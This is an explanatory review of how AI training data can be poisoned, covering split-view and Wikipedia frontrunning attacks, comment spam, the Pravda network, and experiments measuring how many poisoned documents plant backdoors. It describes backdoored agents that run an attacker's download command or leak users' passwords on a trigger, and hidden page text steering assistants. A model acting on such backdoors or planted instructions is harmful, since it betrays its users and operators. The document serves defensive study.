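# Vetting and Cleaning the Data Supply Chain of AI Systems Trained on Internet and User Data

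## The training-data supply chain and how data can attack a model

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as spam filters and chatbots learn their behaviour from examples. A developer gathers data, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs fit the data. A model's data supply chain is all the sources, people and processing steps that data passes through before training. For a large language model, which produces text, much of this chain is outside the developer's control. The data includes web pages that strangers wrote, and it can also include conversations and ratings from the product's own users, which help to train the next version.

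Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Computer security has traditionally worked by keeping outsiders away from sensitive systems. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, explains that this approach fits AI poorly because a model needs a continuing supply of data in large quantities, and developers increasingly get it from outside their own organisations.

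An outsider's text can do damage because of the way training works. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the training algorithm lowers the average, over all tokens in the training set, of

−log p(token | the text before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Every token adds one term to the average, and whoever wrote the text chose that term. There is no term for truth, or for the author's good faith. On a subject that millions of pages discuss, a handful of false pages will probably disappear in the crowd. On a subject or phrase that occurs almost nowhere else, the same handful may be nearly all the evidence the model gets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), writing jointly with American, British and New Zealand agencies, drew the security conclusion: a model takes its decision logic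 from data, so a person who can change the data can change the logic.

### From the web page to the model and back

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released the data and code for every stage of developing its Olmo 3 family of language models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). This makes Olmo 3 a convenient example.

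The first step in the supply chain is collection. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, produces a web crawl, which is a bulk copy of web pages. Common Crawl is a large public archive of these copies. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3. Wikipedia, a frequent target in earlier poisoning research, supplies 0.067%. Site owners decide who may post on their pages, the crawl's operator decides what to copy, and the model developer decides what to keep. Outsiders can still add data to the supply chain by publishing a page or commenting on someone else's. Other data comes from sensors, company records, purchased collections and other models. Data generated by a model is called synthetic.

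Curation turns the raw copies into a dataset. Programs strip out menus, remove duplicates and discard pages that look worthless. For some kinds of model, people also attach labels such as "spam" or "not spam". The developer controls this stage, sometimes through contractors. ETSI regards it as the greatest opportunity for harmful changes, deliberate or accidental, because the people doing the work need access to the raw data and its labels. Unlike a stranger on the web, an employee, a labelling firm or an intruder can change the data at this stage.

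Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, and it uses mostly web text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more of selected mathematics, code and question-answering material, and then on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, from a mix rich in long documents. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 30,000 years to read the 5.9 trillion. Programs therefore check the data, and people read samples at most. Anyone who wants to influence pretraining from outside has to act earlier, when the data is collected.

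Post-training turns a pretrained model into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good answers. (Fine-tuning in general is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset.) Preference tuning uses pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total.

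Sources differ on who can tamper with that small share. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says ordinary web users cannot, because tampering requires access to a later part of the pipeline. But according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically collect instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source contributors, and have trouble vetting it. Someone who signs up as a crowdworker therefore has the required access. An attacker also gains more by tampering with this data, because it directly teaches the model which requests to follow and which to refuse.

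*Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026) notes that a developer may skip the pretraining stage of this sequence and start from an open-weight model, whose parameters another organisation has published. The developer then inherits the effects of the original training data, which they usually cannot inspect.

Using a model does not by itself change its parameters, so what a user types affects only that conversation. Once the operator saves conversations, ratings and corrections and trains on them, however, every user can add to the training data supply, and the operator controls only which contributions to use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its exchanges with users as they happened. A coordinated group fed it offensive material, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore want user feedback handled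 to the same security standard as any other training data.

### What an attacker may want

The usual names for attacks come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by what they violate: availability (the system stops being useful), integrity (it produces what the attacker wants), privacy, or, for generative systems, the restrictions on misuse. Most poisoning research concerns availability and integrity, and most of it studies attackers with one of three aims.

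An attacker may simply want to make the model perform badly, which NIST calls availability poisoning. For example, if a supermarket trained a fruit-sorting camera on photographs from the public, a prankster could upload thousands of pictures with the wrong names, and the camera would mislabel many kinds of fruit. In one of the earliest demonstrations, in 2008, researchers built spam messages full of words that are common in legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on these messages learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked so much real mail that it was useless. An attack on software that generates signatures for computer worms had come two years earlier. Damage of this sort usually shows up in routine accuracy figures.

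A subtler aim is to shift the model's answers on one topic, which is a form of targeted poisoning. Suppose a kettle manufacturer fills discussion forums with invented stories about a rival's kettles cracking. A chatbot trained on those forums then steers buyers towards the manufacturer but answers normally on every other subject. Graf and colleagues describe this attacker as using a future model as a proxy to reach that model's users. A general quality test would miss the change unless it included questions about kettles, and Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against.

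The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Suppose a bank trains a model to screen loan applications, and someone has slipped some old applications containing the words "cobalt heron" into the training set, all marked as approved. The model screens other applications sensibly for years, but approves anyone who writes "cobalt heron". The first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets in 2017, used a small patch in the corner of an image as its trigger. Tests on ordinary inputs do not reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves well when the trigger is absent.

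These categories overlap. If a language model produces gibberish whenever a certain politician's name comes up, Graf and colleagues would count this as degrading the model, while it falls under targeted poisoning in the NIST taxonomy. It also fits the term "backdoor", because the name works as a trigger. For a defender, who supplies the trigger matters more than which category applies. NIST describes backdoor attacks on classifiers as needing control over both the training data and the later input. The attacker does need both when the trigger is a secret phrase, which has no effect until the attacker enters it, but needs to control only the training data when the trigger is a politician's name, because innocent users will type it every day.

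Attackers also differ in how they can change the training data. ETSI separates injection, which adds new examples, from modification of existing examples and from changes to labels alone. Injection requires the least access, since publishing a web page may be enough. Modification generally requires access to the stored dataset. NIST adds "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker supplies an example but cannot choose its label. This attack can be used against services that accept suspicious files from anyone and use antivirus programs to label them. Model poisoning is a different attack, in which someone tampers with the model's parameters directly.

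It is unclear how often these attacks happen outside laboratories. In 2021 ETSI had found no published case in which a compromised data supply chain caused substantial real-world harm, though it warned that such attacks are hard to detect and that the lack of reported cases proves little. ETSI (2025) has since issued a new document under the same title. The evidence cited in 2021 was mostly experimental. In one test, a fairly small number of rogue records in a medical dataset produced large changes in the recommended dose of a blood thinner for more than half of the patients. The NIST taxonomy includes three real incidents, all involving systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them: Tay, mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and a flood of doctored samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.

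### Data that is merely bad

Attackers don't cause most of the flaws in training data. People make mistakes, labels are wrong, and some groups or subjects hardly appear. Outdated pages name last decade's officeholders. Duplicates can make one text count hundreds of times. The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance covers errors, statistical bias, duplicates and missing metadata (the notes on what data is and how it was gathered) in the same chapter as deliberate poisoning.

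There are good reasons to put deliberate and accidental errors through the same checks. A false sentence about a medicine teaches the model the same thing whether its author was lying or confused. Nobody can see intent at intake, so the useful checks examine where an item came from, whether it has changed since, how often it recurs, and whether it contradicts better sources. ETSI similarly notes that methods for assessing data quality also serve security, and vice versa.

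Checks designed to catch accidental problems will miss some attacks, because attackers can adapt to them. In a simulation, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments on crawled pages with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the filters that the Olmo 3 developers use. Of the pages with poisoned comments, 5.5% survived, compared with 7.2% of those with the original comments. The researchers did not consider this difference significant, so the simulation gave no clear evidence that the filters remove poisoned pages at a higher rate than ordinary ones.

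The same difficulty returns after release, because models also lose accuracy through data drift, the gradual change of real-world inputs away from the training data. The joint guidance's rule of thumb is that a slow decline suggests drift and an abrupt change suggests an attack. This is a reasonable first check, but the damage would look like drift if an attacker added a little poison to each update. Intent matters once a reviewer has found something wrong, because a mistake calls for a correction, while a planted example calls for a search through everything else from the same source.

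### Hostile text that a finished model reads

Poisoning is easy to confuse with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a trained model reads while it works. Such attacks succeed because a language model receives both instructions and data as text, and may follow a sentence in a web page as if it were an instruction. In NIST's terms, poisoning requires "training data control", while indirect prompt injection requires "resource control", meaning control over material the model reads at run time.

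The same web page can attack a model during use and through its training data. Suppose a page contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to recommend a certain shop. If an assistant opens the page while helping a customer, the line may distort that conversation, and deleting the line ends the attack. If a crawler copies the page and the line survives curation, it becomes training data. Deleting the page then doesn't fix models already trained on it, and repairing them may require retraining from scratch.

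Some attacks fall between training-data attacks and run-time attacks. Researchers also use "poisoning" to describe planting text in an AI agent's long-term memory or in the document store it searches before answering. This text persists across conversations, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, and an operator can delete it. Hostile text encountered at run time becomes training data if the operator saves the conversation and trains on it.

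### Vetting and sanitising

Defenders have two broad tasks, vetting and sanitising. Vetting means checking a data source, model, application or supplier before accepting it. Sanitising means removing or altering harmful, false, private or low-quality material in the data received, before training. A hospital that buys a collection of labelled X-rays vets the seller when it asks who assigned the labels and who could edit them afterwards. It sanitises the collection when it searches the images for duplicates, doubtful labels and odd marks in the corners.

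In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Sherman (2025) argues that established security practices already cover many risks to AI data, including theft, but that encryption and access controls do not stop poisoning. Poisoned data enters through permitted channels, and encryption then protects it along with the rest of the data. He recommends filtering the data and following a rule he calls "Know Your Supplier", under which an organisation makes sure that its vendors and partners have proper controls.

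How far an organisation can rely on vetting or sanitising depends on where the data comes from. An honest supplier may unknowingly pass on poisoned data, so data from a vetted supplier still needs sanitising. With a web crawl there is hardly anyone to vet, because the pages have countless authors and no trusted curator has looked at them. There is also no original version for comparison. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on sanitising, which the joint guidance recommends repeating before every round of training or fine-tuning. An organisation that adopts another company's finished model usually never sees the training data, so it cannot sanitise it and must rely on vetting the supplier and testing the model.

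## How hostile content gets from the open web into training sets

Filters throw out most of what crawlers collect, so publishing a page is not enough to get it into a training set. Much of the research on poisoning skips this problem by assuming that the attacker can already edit the data. Researchers have since found three ways for an outsider to get content in. Each exploits an assumption that dataset builders make: that a web address still leads to the same content, that a copy of a moderated site is as clean as the site itself, or that the words on a page come from its owner.

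### Addresses that change hands

Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses instead of the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, provides addresses and captions for about 400 million pictures, which users download from the original sites. Publishers distribute datasets this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The content at an address can change after the publisher compiles the list, so users may download different data from what the publisher saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this difference.

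Owners only lease domain names, so when one stops paying, someone else can register the name and choose what the old addresses serve to anyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets and priced the ones for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or the similar COYO-700M. Older datasets had a larger share of images on expired domains, including 6.5% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. But even new datasets are vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, an attacker with $1,000 could already have taken over 0.1% of its images.

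The new owner controls the picture but not the caption, which stays in the published list. To test whether swapping pictures is enough to manipulate a model, the researchers chose useful captions in LAION-400M whose pictures were hosted on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. They swapped the pictures in their own private copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. With 1,000 swapped pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model mislabelled a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time. In a second experiment, also with 1,000 swapped pictures, they made a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent more than 90% of the time.

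This matters because people still download from these lists. The team bought six expired domains for each dataset, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for earlier attacks by checking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found no malicious domains in a sample of a few thousand from LAION-400M. In CC3M, a smaller captioned collection, the closest they found to an attack was a domain reseller showing advertisements.

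A publisher can close this route by listing a cryptographic hash beside each picture's address. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. If the picture changes, its hash will no longer match the listed one, and a downloader can discard it. Six of the datasets now include hashes.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to scrape its live site. Instead, it publishes complete copies, twice a month for the English edition, and model developers train on those. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, which keeps the live site fairly clean, but nobody goes back to correct the copies. If a bad edit is in place when the copying program reaches an article, it stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for making a bad edit just before the program arrives.

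The program copied the articles in a fixed order, starting at a publicly announced time, and took nearly a day. The researchers could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about a third of volunteers' corrections to bad edits took more than an hour. A malicious edit fails if it is made after the program has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer removes it first. With the best timing, an average of 6.5% of malicious edits would have made it into the copy.

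The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners repeated this figure without its caveats, telling organisations that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia". Carlini and colleagues calculated the figure without making any edits. Their calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on abusive addresses, which they expected to keep a real attacker well below that share. The figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit to an ordinary article gets into the copy. Those odds are poor for someone who wants to corrupt the whole encyclopedia, but decent for someone who cares about a single article and can repeat the edit whenever a volunteer removes it.

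Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages the researchers analysed, 22 had a higher figure than English, and the highest was 25.3%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when its pages will be copied. Training sets for those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

To counter attackers who time their edits, Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each copy back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. By the researchers' estimate, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Subtle edits that look fine to a human editor would still get through.

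### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is now a very small part of a large language model's training data. The rest of a web crawl has no published list of addresses to exploit and no moderators who might remove an attacker's text before it is collected, but an attacker cannot know in advance which pages a developer will use. Graf and colleagues considered an attacker who gets around this uncertainty by posting automated comments on a huge number of ordinary websites. Curation programs generally treat a page as a single document, so a stranger's comment under a recipe enters the dataset as part of the recipe page, with nothing to mark it as someone else's words.

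Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability applies only to the pages that passed the step before. For the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4%. The other two come from the simulation described earlier, in which the planted comments were short question-and-answer passages averaging 37.5 words. Applied to a million crawled pages, their rates give the following:

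| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language check | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality score | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The survival rates for the last three steps multiply to the 5.5% already mentioned (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471). The overall chance is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

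If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs about n/p attempts to get n poisoned documents into the dataset. Other researchers have found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. With a success probability of 0.0013, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 pages to get that many into the dataset.

The 190,000 pages were picked at random from the crawl, and only about 6,300 of them have comments. An attacker whose software skips the others needs to post only thousands of comments, which is well within the reach of ordinary comment spam.

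Other factors make the attacker's job harder. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the overall chance would fall to about 0.03%, and the 190,000 pages would become about 820,000. Software can often register accounts automatically, so the real obstacle is probably smaller. The sample also includes only pages that Common Crawl had already saved. An attacker has to comment before the crawler arrives, and comments on pages it skips are wasted.

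Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% figure for comments with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, and conclude that comments could affect more of the data than all of Wikipedia. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of documents in a dataset. Both are also upper limits. Reaching 0.13% would require commenting on every page that has comments, which is tens of millions of pages in a crawl of two billion. Poisoning all of Wikipedia is also impossible. If frontrunning could poison 6.5% of it, as Carlini and colleagues estimate, the attack would reach about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3. Even the pessimistic estimate for comments, 0.03%, is several times higher.

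Graf and colleagues had an AI model rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but the rewritten comments were not significantly more likely to pass. This is probably because the filters score the whole page, and a few dozen words at the bottom barely change the score.

Advertisements failed as a route into training sets, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to place text on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that advertising networks use to fill ad slots. Of more than a million slots that the researchers examined, 93% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some other crawlers do, most slots filled, but usually with a frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. The little text that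 did appear came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers.

The comment estimate also has limits. Graf and colleagues never posted to a live site. They used a private test copy of WordPress, the most common platform for comments, and showed that automated posts appear on the page and survive text extraction. The test copy had WordPress's default settings, whereas a busy site may have a moderator and a spam blocker, and researchers cannot tell from a saved page what protection the server has. The estimate also relies on the filters of one open project. The English-language check alone removes three fifths of the pages that reach it, and a developer building a multilingual model would not use it.

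### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues looked for real split-view attacks and found none, and Graf and colleagues simulated theirs. Government agencies have been more definite that training data is being poisoned. In March 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) revised its guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries. The agencies state that earlier joint reporting confirmed that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data", and that other research from 2025 found several organisations had been victims.

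This statement rests on few sources. In New Zealand's edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the only link on the page with the claim leads to the joint guidance of May 2025. That guidance describes no actual case. It calls split-view and frontrunning attacks "viable threats" and cites as evidence the paper by Carlini and colleagues, who had searched for a real attack without finding one. The statement therefore presents as confirmed what the paper had only shown to be possible.

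The agencies do not name the "other research". The first version of the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), put the share of victims at "around 25% of organisations". This suggests the source is a survey by IO, which sells a platform for managing security compliance. Of the 3,001 security managers IO surveyed in Britain and the United States, 26% said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine reported the survey under the headline *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*.

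That number is hard to take literally. It would mean about 780 victims among the respondents alone, when only a handful of cases are publicly known. Poisoning is difficult to detect even for specialists with full access to the data, and a manager answering a survey may count any bad data, or a manipulated chatbot, as poisoning. The revised guidance replaces the first version's percentage with "several".

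The agencies' statement may still be true, but the sources behind it describe no confirmed attack on data gathered from the open web. The attacks on Tay and VirusTotal were real, but neither involved a web crawl.

Some people openly poison web data. Nightshade, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, lets artists alter their pictures in ways that viewers barely notice but that teach an image generator the wrong associations. Nepenthes, which appeared in 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages and can feed them gibberish. Such tools are meant to make it expensive to take people's work without permission. It is not publicly known whether they have damaged any commercial model. Quality filters are best at catching gibberish, so the mazes probably waste crawler operators' time more than they spoil their data. Altered pictures are harder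 to filter out because they look normal.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case is a group of pro-Kremlin websites called the Pravda network. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes about 150 sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, nearly all copied from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI systems rather than people, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". It inferred this from the sites' activity, since the operators have not explained their purpose.

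NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33.55% of the time and gave no real answer 18.22% of the time. Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile, quotes a NewsGuard passage about "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot looks up while answering, but headlined its report *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*. A chatbot can repeat a Pravda article it has just retrieved without having trained on it, and an operator can stop that by blocking the site.

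A peer-reviewed reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), disputes even the size of the effect. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it. The study put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. The citations came from questions about very specific stories that hardly anyone else had covered. The paper attributes this to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources are scarce, and finds little evidence of grooming.

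The low rates are reassuring for the average user, although 13 questions is a small test. The argument about causes is weaker. It assumes that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of question, but propagandists gain most from subjects that nobody else writes about. Someone who invents a story about a secret laboratory and publishes it on 150 sites both creates the void and fills it. The paper acknowledges that voids can be artificial. Because these chatbots could also search the web, neither audit can show whether a model learned a claim in training or had just looked it up.

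*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl. The crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the two billion pages in a single monthly crawl, but it is far more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. DFRLab cites the backdoor result as a reason for alarm, but it does not follow that the same number of pages could change what a model says about a heavily reported war.

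DFRLab then tested whether propaganda in the crawl had reached an actual model. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. It completed almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian influence campaign, Doppelgänger, although the crawl contained nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models tend to reproduce only text that appears many times in their training data. The researchers could not run the test on the Pravda network itself, because the model's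 training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

Web crawls miss some propaganda by accident. DFRLab examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Many of their sites load articles with scripts, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the articles, just as it misses advertisements that load this way. Press releases on the same sites were in plain text, and Llama could reproduce one of them.

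Counting suspicious pages can also mislead. *The Digital Poisoners*, an independent investigation by the engineer Brandizzi, found almost two million documents from "Pravda-related" domains in Common Crawl for 2024, and about 22,000 in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered dataset from NVIDIA. But his counts go back to 2013, ten years before the English-language site that DFRLab studied began to grow. "Pravda" is Russian for "truth" and a common newspaper title. Two thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have well-known newspapers with that name, so he may have counted much ordinary journalism. He classified only 2.68% of the material as hardcore propaganda.

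Propaganda can also reach training sets through sites that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. A filter that blocks the Pravda sites would not remove a Wikipedia sentence that relies on one of them.

### State media that nobody had to smuggle in

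The clearest evidence that political publishing changes models comes from ordinary state media, which governments produce mainly for human readers. Across six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found state-coordinated text in open training data, ran pretraining experiments, and tested commercial models. The models gave answers more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, since languages differ in many other ways, so the pretraining experiments are important for establishing causation. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models completed phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the paper, though this may only mean that newer models memorise more of everything.

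Whether this counts as poisoning depends on intent, and in most cases the governments were probably not thinking about AI. But it shows that poisoning is much easier in a language with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which matched 118 million state-media articles against web crawls, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. An attacker posting comments would need an enormous campaign to reach a similar share of web data in English.

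Few developers seem to have filtered state propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the technical report on a multilingual model, describes screening out Russian state propaganda, partly because of the Pravda network. The team knew of no earlier model whose developers had done this.

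## How much poisoned data it takes and how long its effects last

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. In a dataset of several trillion tokens, that is several billion tokens, so the volume of data would protect the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. The 250-document figure mentioned earlier comes from their experiments.

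The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard training set for each size had about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a computing budget. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The team also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when the trigger appears.

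To detect gibberish, the researchers measured the perplexity of what the models wrote:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(token | the text before it))

Perplexity is low for fluent text and rises as the tokens become less probable. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

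The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.007% of the smallest training set (6 billion tokens) and 0.00016% of the largest. The attack still worked when the share fell more than fortyfold.

The experiment tested only three doses, so it cannot show whether the threshold stays constant or rises from, say, 110 documents to 240 as the training data grows. Gibberish is also about the easiest behaviour to plant, and the researchers measured it after pretraining but before any post-training.

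They repeated the test with a subtler backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Poison was somewhat less effective when many examples fell into the same batch, the group of examples the algorithm processes before each parameter update. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

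### Planting an action takes more

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent runs a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program. The researchers trained Qwen3-design models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiment, 0.1% of the tokens were poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data to make it a command-line agent, which operates a computer through text commands.

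They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers.

| Trigger | 0.6B parameters | 1.7B | 4B | 4B, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

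The first three columns of figures show the share of requests for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but a reader who sees "92% attack success" may take it for the chance on a single try, which is closer to half. The rare characters worked unevenly across requests. If every request had a 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the backdoor must have worked repeatedly on a few requests and hardly ever on the rest.

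The gap between the triggers is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where fetching a remote script can be a normal step. For the rare characters, the researchers had removed download and installation requests from the test. On ordinary tasks without a trigger, the backdoored agents produced the command at most 0.06% of the time. But the researchers did not report checking set-up requests with other companies' paths, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% is due to the company's name.

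A poison rate of 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents in this corpus. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to reach about 385 million crawled pages. Smaller amounts were much less effective. With 2,500 documents, the rare characters worked on 1.4% of requests at 4 billion parameters, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 tries worked. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. So 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish, but there is no reason to assume they are enough for every backdoor.

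### Does the number matter, or the share?

Collecting more clean data protects a model only if the effect of poisoning depends on the share of poisoned items in the training data rather than their number. The best evidence that the number matters comes from fine-tuning, where experiments take little enough compute that researchers can vary the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the size of the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An automated search for a formula that fitted the results produced

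attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and success approaches a ceiling of 86%. To reach 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers matter less than how little they change.

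The same pattern appears with agents, at a higher threshold. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times to leak its user's passwords and keys when a trigger was present. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

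The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models leaked data on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models leaked that rarely. Clean data therefore trained the models to behave normally on ordinary requests, which helps the attacker keep the backdoor hidden.

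Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that the share of poisoned data matters. Their attack makes a model favor a subject, such as Catholicism, without a trigger. They told another model to love the subject and write short answers to everyday questions, then deleted every answer that referred to it. The remaining answers were still slanted enough to influence a model trained on them. In a test on Google's Gemma 3, the attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 as with 4,000 in a set of 10,000, a 40% share in both cases.

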